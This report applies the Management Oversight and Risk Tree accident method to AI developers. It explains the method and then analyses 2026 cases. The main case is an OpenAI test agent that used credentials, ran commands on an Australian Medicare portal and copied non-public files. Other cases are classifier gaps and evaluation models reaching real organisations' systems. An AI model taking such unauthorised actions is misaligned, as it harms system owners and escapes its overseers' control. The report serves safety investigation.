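# Management Oversight and Risk Tree (MORT) analysis of AI developer failures

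## What MORT is and how its tree is built

The Management Oversight and Risk Tree (MORT) is a method for investigating accidents and appraising safety programmes. W. G. Johnson, who had recently retired as general manager of the US National Safety Council, devised it around 1970 for the American nuclear programme. MORT uses a large diagram of an ideal safety system. An investigator compares each element in the diagram with what the organisation had and marks the elements that fell short.

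A search for a technical fault can end at the part that broke, but MORT also requires the investigator to ask which part of management let the fault through. The investigator asks whether anyone was responsible for checking that part, whether a warning reached someone who could act on it, whether the budget covered the repair, and whether a manager knew of the danger and accepted it. According to Advanced Safety Management's *MORT*, a chapter in a textbook for safety professionals, the method covers management's earlier decisions in much more detail than most other incident investigation models.

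Such questions also arise when something goes wrong at an AI developer, a company or laboratory that trains artificial-intelligence models and offers them to the public or to other firms. Before launching a model, the developer's staff test what it can do, add safeguards such as filters and access limits, and give the results to someone with the authority to decide whether, when and to whom to release it. Johnson had reactors and workshops in mind, not software. The only known published MORT analysis of a system built on machine learning concerns the 2018 crash of an Uber test vehicle, so an analyst who places an AI company's safeguards on the tree is adapting the method and has to justify the adaptation for each box.

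### Origin and editions

*Hazard Analysis* (2011), an article in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia of occupational safety, describes how factory work left managers to make decisions about dangers that only their workers faced. In the late 1920s Heinrich, who wrote the first comprehensive theory of safety management, wanted managers to act on the causes of accidents. But safety specialists of his time looked for those causes where worker and machine met, in unsafe acts and unsafe conditions. MORT moved the search up to the conditions that management controls.

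*MORT User's Manual* (Knox and Eicher, 1992) paraphrases the argument in Johnson's original proposal that an investigator first needs a description of the ideal system to know what information to seek after an accident. Unlike a broken part, a review that nobody held leaves nothing behind to find, so an investigator will notice its absence only with a list of the reviews that should have taken place.

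Johnson sorted safety programmes into five levels. A company at the lowest level does less than regulations require. Leading industrial firms and the nuclear programme were at the fourth. The fifth did not yet exist, and he meant to create it by combining the "system safety" methods of the military and aerospace industries with the best occupational practice and newer work in the behavioural and organisational sciences. He thought moving up one level might cut a company's yearly rate of disastrous accidents by a factor of ten, and the study aimed for a tenfold improvement on the nuclear programme's already good record. Knox and Eicher give no before-and-after accident rates that would show whether the programme met this goal.

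The first MORT text appeared in 1971, and a trial followed at the National Reactor Testing Station in Idaho. The station's operating contractor, Aerojet Nuclear Company, already had a well-established safety programme and was borrowing techniques from NASA and the Department of Defense. Johnson and three Aerojet employees, Robert Nertney, Jack Clark and Jack Ford, spent the next two years trying out the concepts in daily operation, under a committee of senior managers. This work led to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *The management oversight and risk tree* (1973), a 459-page volume that specialists know by its report number, SAN 821-2. (Knox and Eicher name the sponsor as the Energy Research and Development Administration, but that agency took over from the Commission only in 1975.) In August 1974 the sponsors set up a centre at Aerojet to train their own staff and their contractors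 in the method.

The Noordwijk Risk Initiative (NRI) Foundation, which keeps MORT's documents available, lists fire, occupational disease, radiation and nuclear criticality among the risks the wider programme addressed, in settings from air and road transport to mines. That range gives some support to the description of the tree as "universal". But every risk listed is a danger to people or equipment, so the list doesn't show whether the tree also covers harm spread through text or code.

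Knox and Eicher wrote their manual to help newcomers, who they concede would likely find a first encounter with only the chart and the 1973 text "somewhat overwhelming". The manual turns each box on the chart into a question. The NRI Foundation describes it as a distillation of 450 pages of main text into 42 pages of questions, with more than 120 references back to the text. The manual was clearly meant to accompany that text, but people now use the chart and manual without it. This matters when judging a finished analysis, because the detailed criteria for calling an element adequate are in the 1973 text, and the manual gives mostly questions and short comments.

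The Noordwijk group published its own edition in 2002, in British English, and kept the structure of the 1992 chart. The second edition, *NRI MORT User's Manual* (Kingston, Koornneef and colleagues, 2009), began as a translation into Dutch, in partnership with the Royal Dutch Navy. The translators first had to clarify the English, and some of the clarifications required changes to the tree. Two teams reviewed each other's ideas for two years before they agreed on the new edition. It renumbers some branches, including SB2 and SB3, and renames SA2, "amelioration" in the 1992 manual, as "stabilisation and restoration". The same code can therefore refer to different boxes in two analyses, so an analyst should say which edition a code comes from. The rest of this report uses the codes with their 1992 meanings.

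### The top of the tree

Johnson based the form of the diagram on fault tree analysis, a technique that Bell Telephone Laboratories created in 1962 to evaluate the safety of the Minuteman missile's launch control system. The analyst writes an unwanted event at the top, works down through its causes tier by tier, and connects the tiers with logic gates. An AND gate means that the upper event occurs only if all the events beneath it occur together, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. For example, a fire needs fuel, oxygen and heat at the same time, so an AND gate connects these three to the fire. A spark or a match can supply the heat, so an OR gate connects those two to the heat one tier further down.

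Engineers build a new fault tree for each system, whereas the MORT tree is ready-made. Knox and Eicher count over 1,500 basic elements in it, grouped under nearly 100 broader problems. The user strikes out whatever is irrelevant to the case and may draw an extra branch for anything the chart lacks. The bottom level of a fault tree consists of component failures with known failure rates, from which engineers can calculate the probability of the top event. A MORT analysis produces judgements on whether each element was good enough, rather than a probability.

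The upper tiers of the 1992 tree look like this:

| Code | Box | What the analyst asks |
|---|---|---|
| T | Top event | What happened, why, and what were the losses? |
| S | Specific control factors | Which controls on this particular activity did people overlook or omit? |
| SA1 | Accident | What harmful flow or condition reached a person or a thing of value? |
| SA2 | Amelioration | Did the response afterwards limit the harm? |
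| M | Management system factors | Could the management system deliver what the organisation had promised? |
| MA1 | Policy | Was there a written, current policy, broad enough for the problems likely to arise? |
| MA2 | Implementation | Did the organisation carry out the policy, and tell the policy's makers where it could not? |
| MA3 | Risk assessment system | Did managers get the information they needed to judge the risk that remained? |
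| R | Assumed risks | Which specific risks had someone with the authority to do so accepted? |

The first letter of a code gives the branch and the second gives the tier, so SB boxes lie under SA boxes, with SC and SD boxes below them. Lower tiers use lowercase letters and numbers. For example, SD5-b3 covers errors in carrying out a task, under supervision (SD5). Some parts of the tree appear in several places. The questions about technical information under SD1 apply to the job on which the accident happened, and the same questions appear under MB2, where the analyst applies them to the company's whole system for assessing risk. Knox and Eicher defend the repetition on the grounds that asking a question twice does less harm than never asking it.

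Directly below the loss, the tree splits into one branch for oversights and omissions, which covers S and M, and one for assumed risks (R). Investigators first place every contributing factor under oversights and omissions. They move it to R only if they can show that someone at the proper level of management had analysed that specific risk and accepted it. A danger nobody had thought of therefore stays under oversights and omissions.

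An AND gate joins S and M. Read literally, this means that an oversight requires both a failed control on the job and a weakness in management behind it. Knox and Eicher justify the gate only briefly, saying that the two had occurred together in experience with MORT up to that time. They are generalising from past cases and don't say how many there were. The gate also doesn't fit strict fault-tree logic, in which the inputs to an AND gate suffice to produce the output, because an organisation can run for years with a poor policy and a missing control without suffering a loss. Knox and Eicher themselves call the formal rules of construction "not precisely applicable" to the MORT diagram.

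The gate makes better sense as a rule that investigators who find a failed control must also examine management before they finish. Suppose a developer's output filter stopped working after a software update. That finding belongs in S. In M, the investigator would ask whether the company had a rule that someone must recheck safeguards after an update, and who would have enforced it. Examining how management normally works can also suggest details of the accident to investigate further, which is one of the two reasons Knox and Eicher give for drawing M as a separate branch.

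One objection to MORT is that an investigator who starts from the premise that management failed will tend to find that it did. The investigator can still judge every box in M adequate, but the AND gate then leaves only two explanations, that someone properly accepted the risk or that the investigation missed something. The chart has no place for a technical failure that happened under sound management and without an accepted risk. Whether such failures occur is an empirical question that can't be settled by how the chart is drawn.

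In S, the boxes run in time order from left to right, and causes lead upward from the detailed to the general. The investigator reasons backward from the harm through the events before it. M has no time order because it describes how the organisation works on any day. Knox and Eicher phrase the M questions in the present tense, as if for an appraisal, and leave the accident investigator to change them to the past tense.

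Under MA1, the analyst asks whether a policy document exists, whether it covers the main motives for safety, including humane concern, cost and legal compliance, and whether staff can carry it out without conflict. MA2 covers what happens to the policy afterwards, with boxes for the duties of line managers and staff departments, the flow of information up and down the organisation, directives, budgets, delays and accountability. For the last box in the group, "vigor and example", Knox and Eicher suggest asking whether people tell stories about a manager's vigour in support of safety. If they don't, the manager's example may have been too weak.

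MA3 is the largest part of M. Its branches cover the company's safety goals (MB1), its technical information (MB2), its process for analysing hazards before work starts (MB3) and its reviews of the safety programme itself (MB4). Findings in M concern the total management system, so recommendations based on them will also bear on many other possible accidents, as the ILO Encyclopaedia points out.

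Analysts can also use the same chart for appraisal, before anything has gone wrong. A dashed line connects an alternative top event, a possible future loss, to the chart, and the analyst works down from there. An AI developer would use this version before a launch.

### Accidents and incidents

MORT defines "incident" more narrowly than companies do in ordinary use, where the word often covers everything from a near miss to a disaster. In MORT, an accident is an unwanted flow of energy, or a harmful condition in the environment, that gets past missing or inadequate barriers and injures people or damages property or the process. An incident is the failure of the barriers or controls without that injury or damage. Every accident contains an incident, as the 1992 tree shows by including "incident" in the heading of SB2, the box for barriers and controls. An incident becomes an accident when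 something harmful is in motion and a person or a thing of value is in its way.

Suppose a chatbot has an output filter that blocks instructions for making poisons, and an update disables the filter for a weekend. The company has had an incident if nobody asks about poisons before Monday, and an accident if a user gets the instructions and makes a neighbour ill. The technical fault is the same in both cases, and the management failure behind it may be too, so incidents are worth investigating. The 1992 manual has a box for studies of near misses that supervisors and workers report. It calls them "reported significant observations" because the better-known term, "critical incident", would confuse people in the nuclear industry.

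The distinction affects how much of the tree applies. The questions under SA2 cover emergency action, medical help and telling relatives and officials. A condition on the gate above them limits their use to cases where an accident has occurred.

Knox and Eicher expect an accident to have many causes. Errors in planning and operation usually come first and leave the organisation unable to adjust when people, procedures or equipment change. The manual recommends a separate analysis of each change the investigator detects, whether planned or unplanned. In the chatbot case, the investigator should begin with the update.

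### Less than adequate

The analyst judges each box either adequate or "less than adequate" (LTA). The 1992 manual phrases its questions, such as "Was the plan adequate?", so that LTA always marks a fault.

The verdict applies to an element of the system, not to a person. Knox and Eicher want investigators to discuss what in the management system failed, "not who". They report that blameworthy failures by individual workers are few. They require proof that the hazard analysis, hazard detection by supervisors or managers, and the safety review of procedures were all adequate before an investigator attributes an unsafe act to an employee. After a faulty update, an investigator would therefore check these safeguards before attributing the failure to the engineer who merged it.

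The weak point in judging something "adequate" is the standard used. Knox and Eicher admit that the verdict is partly subjective, since it depends on which criteria the analyst selects and how he applies them. The Commission's text supplied criteria for a nuclear contractor of the 1970s, drawn from the best practice of the day, but it has none for an output filter or a test of a model's abilities. An analyst of an AI developer must take criteria from elsewhere, such as the company's published commitments, a regulation or its competitors' practice, and should write the chosen criterion next to the verdict so that readers can see that an LTA rests on more than the analyst's opinion.

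The analyst records the verdict on each box with a colour. Every box starts blue, which means that more information is needed. The analyst changes it to red if the evidence shows a deficiency or green if the element appears adequate, and leaves it blue if the evidence supports neither judgement. The analyst crosses out in black any box that does not apply.

In the invented poison case, the investigator colours the box for barriers (SB2) red because, according to the logs, the filter did not run. The investigator colours the box for emergency action, under SA2, green if staff restored the filter promptly after the first report. The box for policy (MA1) stays blue until the investigator has seen the company's safety policy. The investigator marks the box for rescuing trapped victims with a black cross.

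The investigation is complete once the analyst has dealt with every box, though some will still be blue for lack of evidence. An outsider who works from a developer's public statements should expect many blue boxes, especially in M, where the evidence consists of budgets, internal directives and meeting minutes. Colouring such a box red or green would be a mistake, because the lack of published evidence does not show whether the item was deficient.

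Knox and Eicher advise using the chart as a working paper, with facts noted in the margins, and writing the report separately. In the typical course of work they describe, an accident report by someone who did not use MORT seems complete on a first reading. On a second reading, with the chart alongside, the analyst starts to notice gaps in the account of what happened and to ask why it happened. The analyst then works slowly through the whole tree, after tracing on a separate sheet how the harm travelled and which barriers stood in its path.

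## Tracing the harm, the barriers and the response

Analysts trace the harm on a separate sheet called an energy trace and barrier analysis (ETBA). It lists both the barriers that were in the harm's path and those that should have been. According to the NRI Foundation, ETBA is integral to applying MORT but can also be used on its own.

### The opening steps

The analyst first states the loss at the top of the tree. Knox and Eicher ask for the number and type of injuries, the amount of property damage and the length of any stoppage, and they also count lower morale and bad publicity as losses. The statement should make clear what was harmed. An AI agent, for example, is a model that carries out a task in many steps on its own, such as by browsing websites and running programs. If one caused the harm, the analyst could write "An AI agent copied non-public files from a government server", which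 identifies the loss and shows that the barriers around those files need examining. "An AI agent went rogue" would not describe a loss.

The analyst next chooses the first and last dates the analysis will cover, and this choice affects the findings. A span limited to the day of the harm leaves out earlier mistakes in preparation and the later response. A rule adapted to AI developers would start the span with the decision that set the system running, such as a decision to launch or test it, and end it when the developer has repaired the damage and told the people affected.

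The analyst then names each harmful flow (SB1) and each target (SB3). Knox and Eicher ask whether the flow was a functional part of the system. On a grinding machine, the turning wheel is functional and a flying fragment is not. An agent that collects statistics needs to request public web pages, but not to run commands on the server behind them. If the flow served no function, the analyst asks whether anyone controlled it and whether control was practicable. If it served a function, the analyst asks whether rules kept it away from vulnerable targets and whether someone could have diverted it. A developer could divert an agent's page requests by giving the agent a saved copy of the statistics to search.

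Next, the analyst lists every barrier (SB2 and SC2). The chart has boxes for barriers on the source, barriers between source and target, barriers on the target, and separation in time or space. In an AI company, training a model to refuse certain requests is a barrier on the source, and an output filter is a barrier between source and target. The password on a customer's database is a barrier on the target, and an isolated test environment separates source and target in space. SB2 also covers controls on the movement of the target, such as an age limit that keeps children away from a chatbot. Knox and Eicher don't require the analyst to put each barrier in the right box, as long as the list is complete.

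The list includes "paper barriers", such as written procedures. AI developers have many of these, for example a rule that staff may run an unreleased model only in an isolated environment. A written rule works only if people follow it, so the analyst should record next to each one what made people comply.

Harm often happens in stages. For example, a thief steals a password, uses it to enter a system and then copies the records. SB4 covers the events that led up to the harm, and from its lower boxes the analyst returns to SB1 and SB2 for each earlier stage. Each stage therefore gets its own rows in the ETBA table, which has columns for flow, target, barrier, verdict and evidence.

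### What can stand for energy

Energy is a natural starting point in a workshop, where heat, voltage and moving parts injure people. An analyst studying an AI developer has to replace energy with something else, and the choices below are adaptations that do not come from the MORT manual.

One candidate is harmful text. In the invented poison case, the instructions flow from the chatbot to the user, and the poison flows from the user to the neighbour. The output filter is a barrier in the first stage of this trace, and the sale restrictions on the ingredients are a barrier in the second.

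Another harmful flow is an action that an agent takes with real credentials, meaning the passwords and keys that give access to a system. If an agent with a shop's database password deletes the week's orders, the command is the flow and the orders are the target. Disclosed data can also be a harmful flow. In that case the data leave the place where they were safe, and the target is the person the records describe or the organisation that relied on their secrecy.

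A critic could reply that information differs from energy in ways that matter. An engineer can measure a cable's voltage before anyone touches it, and a high voltage endangers anyone who does. Text has no comparable measure, since the same paragraph of toxicology may help a doctor treat a patient or a poisoner choose a dose. Energy also dissipates, whereas a leaked file remains just as revealing however many times it is copied.

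MORT's definition of an accident covers an unwanted transfer of "energy or environmental condition", so it can include harms without a physical impact. A tank with too little oxygen, for example, can kill a worker although nothing has struck him. By analogy, a password left on a public page is a harmful condition for the system it opens. However, the definition doesn't make such digital cases measurable. An engineer can calculate how thick a machine guard must be from the speed of the fragments it has to stop, but no similar calculation shows how strict an output filter must be. An analyst can still trace the harm without that calculation if they can name a source, a route, a target and a moment at which a barrier could have stopped it.

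Slow harm spread over many users fails this test. Suppose a chatbot flatters people, and over a year some of them come to depend on it and withdraw from their friends. The harm has no date, and no single message caused it. A filter that checks each message could correctly pass them all, and the analyst would colour it green. Investigators of occupational disease face a similar difficulty and measure exposure instead. An analyst could likewise treat months of use as the dose and all users as the target. Barriers that act over time, such as limits on use or regular surveys of users, would then belong in the table. But without evidence that harm rises with use, the SB1 box stays blue.

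Omissions also fit poorly. A chatbot that fails to tell a user with chest pain to call an ambulance sends out nothing harmful. The heart attack is the harmful condition, and the chatbot belongs in the barrier column, if anyone had reason to rely on it as a barrier.

### The four barrier verdicts

When a barrier is less than adequate, the analyst records how it fell short. The boxes under SC2 offer four verdicts.

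"None possible" means that no barrier could have been in place at that point. For example, once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), it can't put an output filter on the copies that other people run on their own computers. But the verdict depends on which point in the sequence the analyst considers. Before publication, withholding the weights would have been an effective barrier. An analyst should therefore go back to the last point at which a barrier was possible before choosing this verdict.

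A barrier "failed" if it was in place and working but didn't stop the harm. For example, an output filter failed if it checked a request in a rare language for a poison recipe and classed it as harmless.

"Not used" applies if the barrier existed but people didn't use it or used it wrongly. For example, an engineer may run a test outside the company's isolated test environment to save a few hours.

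"Not provided" means a barrier was possible but nobody supplied it. For example, a developer may have built a filter for its chatbot's answers but nothing to check the commands its agents send to other computers. On the chart, this box is under "not used", next to the box for errors in using a barrier. Knox and Eicher illustrate the difference with safety glasses: a worker may wear them improperly, or the employer may never have supplied them.

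The verdicts lead to different repairs. A failed filter needs better engineering, an unused test environment needs supervision, and a missing check needs to be built. On the chart, "none possible" (R2) and "not provided" (R3) also carry assumed-risk flags. The analyst then asks whether a manager at the proper level accepted the risk of working without the barrier, since the flag alone does not show that anyone did.

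### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing opened non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance, runs this website. OpenAI admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation and that it should have responded better.

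*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (IT-Online, 2026) quotes much of that statement. The model was experimental, OpenAI did not intend to release it, and it ran without the full safeguards of the company's public products. Its task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, and OpenAI expected it to use published statistics. According to *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (Anews, 2026), the model had difficulty getting the figures and then took unauthorised actions. At Services Australia it ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.

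Accounts differ on the date of the access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* gives 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on nearly 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament, gives around 4 to 5 am on 19 June, eastern Australian time. It was still 18 June in California, so both dates can be right.

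The top event could read "An agent under test copied non-public files and credentials from a Services Australia server and wrote files to it." The time span runs from the start of the test to 6 October, when OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney.

In MORT's terms, this event is better classed as an accident than an incident, so SA2 applies, because it caused losses to property and process. Non-public files left the agency, and its staff had to secure the server while others carried out a forensic investigation. The case for calling it an incident is that the portal held only aggregate statistics and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the hack as minor, as HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported.

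The table below applies ETBA to the public facts. The third column shows whether each barrier or control was adequate. The fourth column shows how it fell short, and can be blue even when the third is red.

| Flow and target | Barrier or control | Colour | How it fell short | Public facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands from the agent to the portal's server | The model's training to keep to published data | Red | Blue: failed or not provided | The model went beyond published data |
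| Same | Safeguards from OpenAI's public products | Blue | Blue: not used or not provided | The model ran without the full set |
| Same | OpenAI's network restrictions | Red | Blue: failed, not used or not provided | The commands reached the portal; OpenAI later added restrictions |
| Same | OpenAI's monitoring of the test | Red | Blue: failed, not used or not provided | A later review found the access in August |
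| Same | Services Australia's monitoring | Red | Blue: failed, not used or not provided | Government systems did not detect the access |
| Files and credentials from the portal to OpenAI | The portal's access controls | Red | Failed | The agent retrieved non-public material |
| Same | Limits on what OpenAI kept of the material | Blue | Blue | An investigator would need OpenAI's storage records |
| Possible flow to patients' records | Separation of the portal from the claims systems | Green | Does not apply | Officials describe the systems as separate |

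The row on public-product safeguards remains blue because the analyst needs to know which safeguards were missing. A filter for dangerous chat answers would have made no difference, but a check on the agent's commands might have. If OpenAI connected such a check to the test environment and someone switched it off, the verdict is "not used". If nobody ever connected one, the verdict is "not provided" and the R3 flag applies.

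The red rows apply OpenAI's own standard, since the company said that the access "should not have happened". Nearly all the evidence about what the agent did also comes from OpenAI. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese promised investigators would examine why government systems had missed the breach. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government has since finished a rapid review and accepted its 18 recommendations in full, but did not release the findings. Those findings could settle several of the blue boxes, especially those about Services Australia.

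Before the agent turned to the Medicare portal, it tried to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but the institute's access controls stopped it. In MORT's terms, the attempt was an incident, because OpenAI's barriers had already failed but the institute's own barrier prevented a loss. The attempt also belongs under SB4 as a precursor, because an alarm at that point could have given OpenAI's staff a chance to stop the run before the agent entered the Medicare portal.

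OpenAI named two more organisations whose systems its models had accessed, and each needs its own trace. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve reporting configuration and aggregate survey statistics. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this should have been open to outsiders. The analyst needs the department's access policy to tell whether the agents crossed a barrier at all. A similar question arises for the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, because its public mapping tool supplied the credentials that the model used.

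### The response after the harm

Under SA2, Knox and Eicher ask whether "all concerned parties" responded adequately, so the branch applies to Services Australia as well as OpenAI. They also ask whether the organisation had planned its response in advance, because a good outcome may be due to luck.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
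| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the access by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |
| 29 September | OpenAI's apology appears | 102 |
| 6 October | Kwon appears at the hearing | 109 |

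The 83 days before the email consist of two delays with different causes. For the first 54 days, as far as the public record shows, OpenAI didn't know about the access. It found out only because its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models, led it to review earlier training and test runs, of which there were billions. That delay is mainly a matter of monitoring. For the next 29 days, OpenAI's security team had a record of the access, but Services Australia had no warning. SA2 applies most directly to this second delay.

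The box for preventing a second accident covers whether people acted to prevent further losses. To meet this criterion, a company that knows of a hole in someone else's system need only tell the owner in time to close it. Albanese's government learned of the weakness in the portal only from OpenAI's email, so for those 29 days anyone else who found it could have used it too. This box is red, even though no public evidence shows that anyone did.

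Emergency action remains blue because an investigator would need to know when OpenAI cut the model's access to outside sites and whether the model ran on other tasks in the meantime. The company has added network restrictions and monitoring, but their timing matters just as much. The boxes for rescue and medical services get a black cross because they don't apply.

Repair, which MORT places under "rehabilitation", here means securing the portal and dealing with what the agent copied. Services Australia was already securing the portal on 14 September, and OpenAI has promised technical help. To deal with the copied material, the agency has to replace the exposed credentials and OpenAI has to delete its copies, or account for them if investigators need them as evidence. The box is blue until someone confirms that both have done so.

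The last part of SA2 covers telling people what happened. Knox and Eicher ask whether there was a plan for this and whether the proper officials received the facts accurately and promptly.

It is doubtful that OpenAI had a plan. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that Kwon told the hearing the company had been "trying to come up with a standard to apply to our voluntary actions". Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* covered a statement about a separate case, in which OpenAI said that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour by models. These statements are enough to colour the box for the plan red. The lack of an industry standard may explain the gap, but it didn't prevent OpenAI from writing its own procedure.

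MORT sets no time limit for judging timeliness, and neither did the law. Disclosure of such incidents was at the companies' discretion, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Kwon testified that OpenAI had since notified New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours. Applying that figure to the whole 83 days would be unfair, because live alarms now monitor the company's training runs, whereas staff in August were searching old records. The comparison is fairer for the 29 days after staff had found the access. The box is red. Kwon himself called the response "not good enough" and said it was better to inform people even with partial information.

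The message also went to the wrong place. OpenAI wrote to an address where members of the public report security weaknesses. Kwon explained that staff had seen a "technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. Such an inbox is suitable for an outside researcher who notices a flaw, but OpenAI's own model had already gone through the flaw and taken files. The company could also reach senior ministers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles about a week before the email. The investigator would need to establish whether Altman knew of the breach by then.

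The email of 10 September said OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the company's later statement lists credentials among what the model retrieved. The review may have found more after the email was sent, or the word may mean different things in the two texts. Either way, an agency that relied on the email could have left exposed passwords in use, so the analyst should colour accuracy red for that date. This also shows a drawback of notifying early, since first reports will contain more errors. OpenAI's new procedure combines immediate notice with regular updates, which addresses the problem if the updates correct earlier errors.

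Part of the remaining delay was on the government's side. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am on a Thursday, and security staff found it in a "daily sweep" at 2.12 pm on the Friday, almost 36 hours later. A daily sweep should have found it on the Thursday. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator nine days after the email. A MORT analysis of Services Australia would colour the handling of that inbox red, but this would not improve the verdict on OpenAI.

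Albanese told the public two weeks after the email, and OpenAI published its apology five days after that. The boxes within SA2 conflict here, because news of an open weakness can attract the second accident that the first box is meant to prevent. The owner of the system should therefore hear first, and the public once the owner has fixed the weakness. The analyst can't yet judge whether two weeks was too long, because it isn't clear when the portal became safe. A legal time limit may apply in later cases. The Australian review recommended that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, though the length of the reporting period was still unclear when the government accepted the recommendation in November.

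## Finding who was responsible for a safeguard

A barrier table shows that a safeguard fell short but doesn't explain why. To find the reasons, the investigator turns to the box for controls (SC1), which Knox and Eicher follow with six branches, SD1 to SD6. Maintenance (SD3), inspection (SD4) and supervision (SD5) cover the daily work of keeping a safeguard in order. MA2, the implementation of policy, covers the same work at company level. An investigator who finds under SD4 that nobody checked a filter then asks under MA2 whether the check was part of anyone's job.

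The AI examples below, and the AI questions in the first table, are adaptations.

### Maintenance and inspection

SD3 and SD4 have the same layout. For each, the analyst looks at the plan and then at how well people carried it out.

The plan should cover everything that needs checking, and Knox and Eicher also ask whether management knew which areas the plan left out. One example involves classifiers, programs that check a model's incoming and outgoing messages and block dangerous material. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, drawing on a risk report that the AI developer Anthropic published in August 2026, said that the company's classifiers against biological weapons had not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months. Staff could have tested the classifiers on other traffic every day without noticing, because the fault was in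 where the classifiers ran. An investigator would ask for the list of where they should have been running and ask who kept it up to date.

The plan should schedule checks often enough to catch unwanted changes. A fixed interval suits a fire extinguisher, which changes slowly, but a classifier can become less effective on the day its developer updates the model, so each update should trigger a check. The plan should also state what training the inspector needs, because someone who can confirm that a classifier is on may be unable to judge whether it still recognises a dangerous request.

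Knox and Eicher want a log on the equipment itself, like the inspection tag on a fire extinguisher, in addition to any records in an office. An isolated test environment, or sandbox, could have a similar record of who last tested it for an outside connection and when. The engineer starting a run would then see at once if the test was out of date.

Under execution, the analyst asks whether the staff had enough time and whether the maintenance itself caused a failure. For example, an engineer might switch off a classifier to repair it and forget to switch it back on.

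Anthropic's training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, had a maintenance plan with named owners. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company froze changes to these environments for about a month in April and asked their owners to test and fix them. Repaired environments had to be recertified before they returned to training. Staff flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in use. Execution fell short of the plan because human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in training.

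### Supervision

Knox and Eicher call the first-line supervisor a "key man" in worksite safety. At an AI developer, the nearest equivalent is probably the person who leads an evaluation or the engineer on call for a live model. The investigator has to find out who filled this role, because job titles may not make it clear.

The first questions under SD5 are whether the supervisor had time to examine the job thoroughly and, if he had recently taken it over, whether his predecessor passed on the safety information. An engineer who switches off a classifier on Friday and joins another team on Monday may be the only person who knows it is off.

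If the accident involved more than one department, the analyst asks whether the supervisor coordinated them. Knox and Eicher don't want coordination left to the workers. In an AI company, one team may run the test, another maintain the classifier and a third manage the network. Each can assume that another has closed the outside connection.

If a supervisor knew of a hazard and didn't correct it, the analyst asks whether he lacked the time, the budget or the authority to stop the work. A developer might let the on-call engineer suspend a test immediately but require a vice-president's approval to take a product offline. Such limits should be in writing, because otherwise it is hard to tell whether an engineer who waited for approval made a mistake or followed custom.

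The authority to switch a safeguard off matters just as much, because developers do this deliberately to measure what a model can do. In a letter to Meta about one such test, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the company's "governance for authorizing reduced safety guardrails during model evaluation". An investigator would ask who approved the reduction, for which runs, and what protection replaced the safeguard.

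### Management's part

Under MA2, Knox and Eicher look for a written statement of safety responsibility that runs from the head of the company down to each employee. They say staff departments, including purchasing, should also have specific safety functions. Purchasing is relevant when a developer buys its tests from another company.

Directives should set out how people review and monitor hazards, and leave no gaps between different groups' work. The budget has to cover other departments' safety duties as well as the safety group's. Line managers should be accountable for the safety functions under them, and the company needs a way to measure how well they perform.

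| Box | Question about an AI safeguard | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| SD3 and SD4, plan and schedule | Who checks the classifier after a model update, and which products or users does the check omit? | Test plans, list of places where the classifier runs |
| SD4, log | Who confirmed that the test environment had no outside connection, and when? | Dated connection tests |
| SD5, handover | Who told the new team leader which safeguards were off? | Handover notes |
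| SD5, coordination | Who had to tell the other teams about a change in network settings? | Change records, messages |
| SD5, authority | Who may switch the classifier off, and who may stop a run without asking? | Access permissions, written limits |
| MA2, line and staff responsibility | Which post is responsible for the safeguard, and to whom does its holder report? | Job descriptions, organisation charts |
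| MA2, directives | Does a company rule require the check, and does it bind outside testers? | Policies, contracts |
| MA2, budget and delays | Who pays for the check, and which manager hears when it is late? | Budgets, project plans |
| MA2, accountability | How does the company judge the responsible manager's work on safety? | Performance reviews |

### The misconfigured evaluations of 2026

In 2026, models from four developers reached the systems of real organisations during tests that should have been isolated. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Developers use them before a release to learn how well a model could carry out a cyberattack.

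Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models gained access to three organisations' systems. The models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring so that their underlying ability could be measured. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did, "due to a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". Anthropic says that neither company knew about the misconfiguration and that both could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. It also says that checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped.

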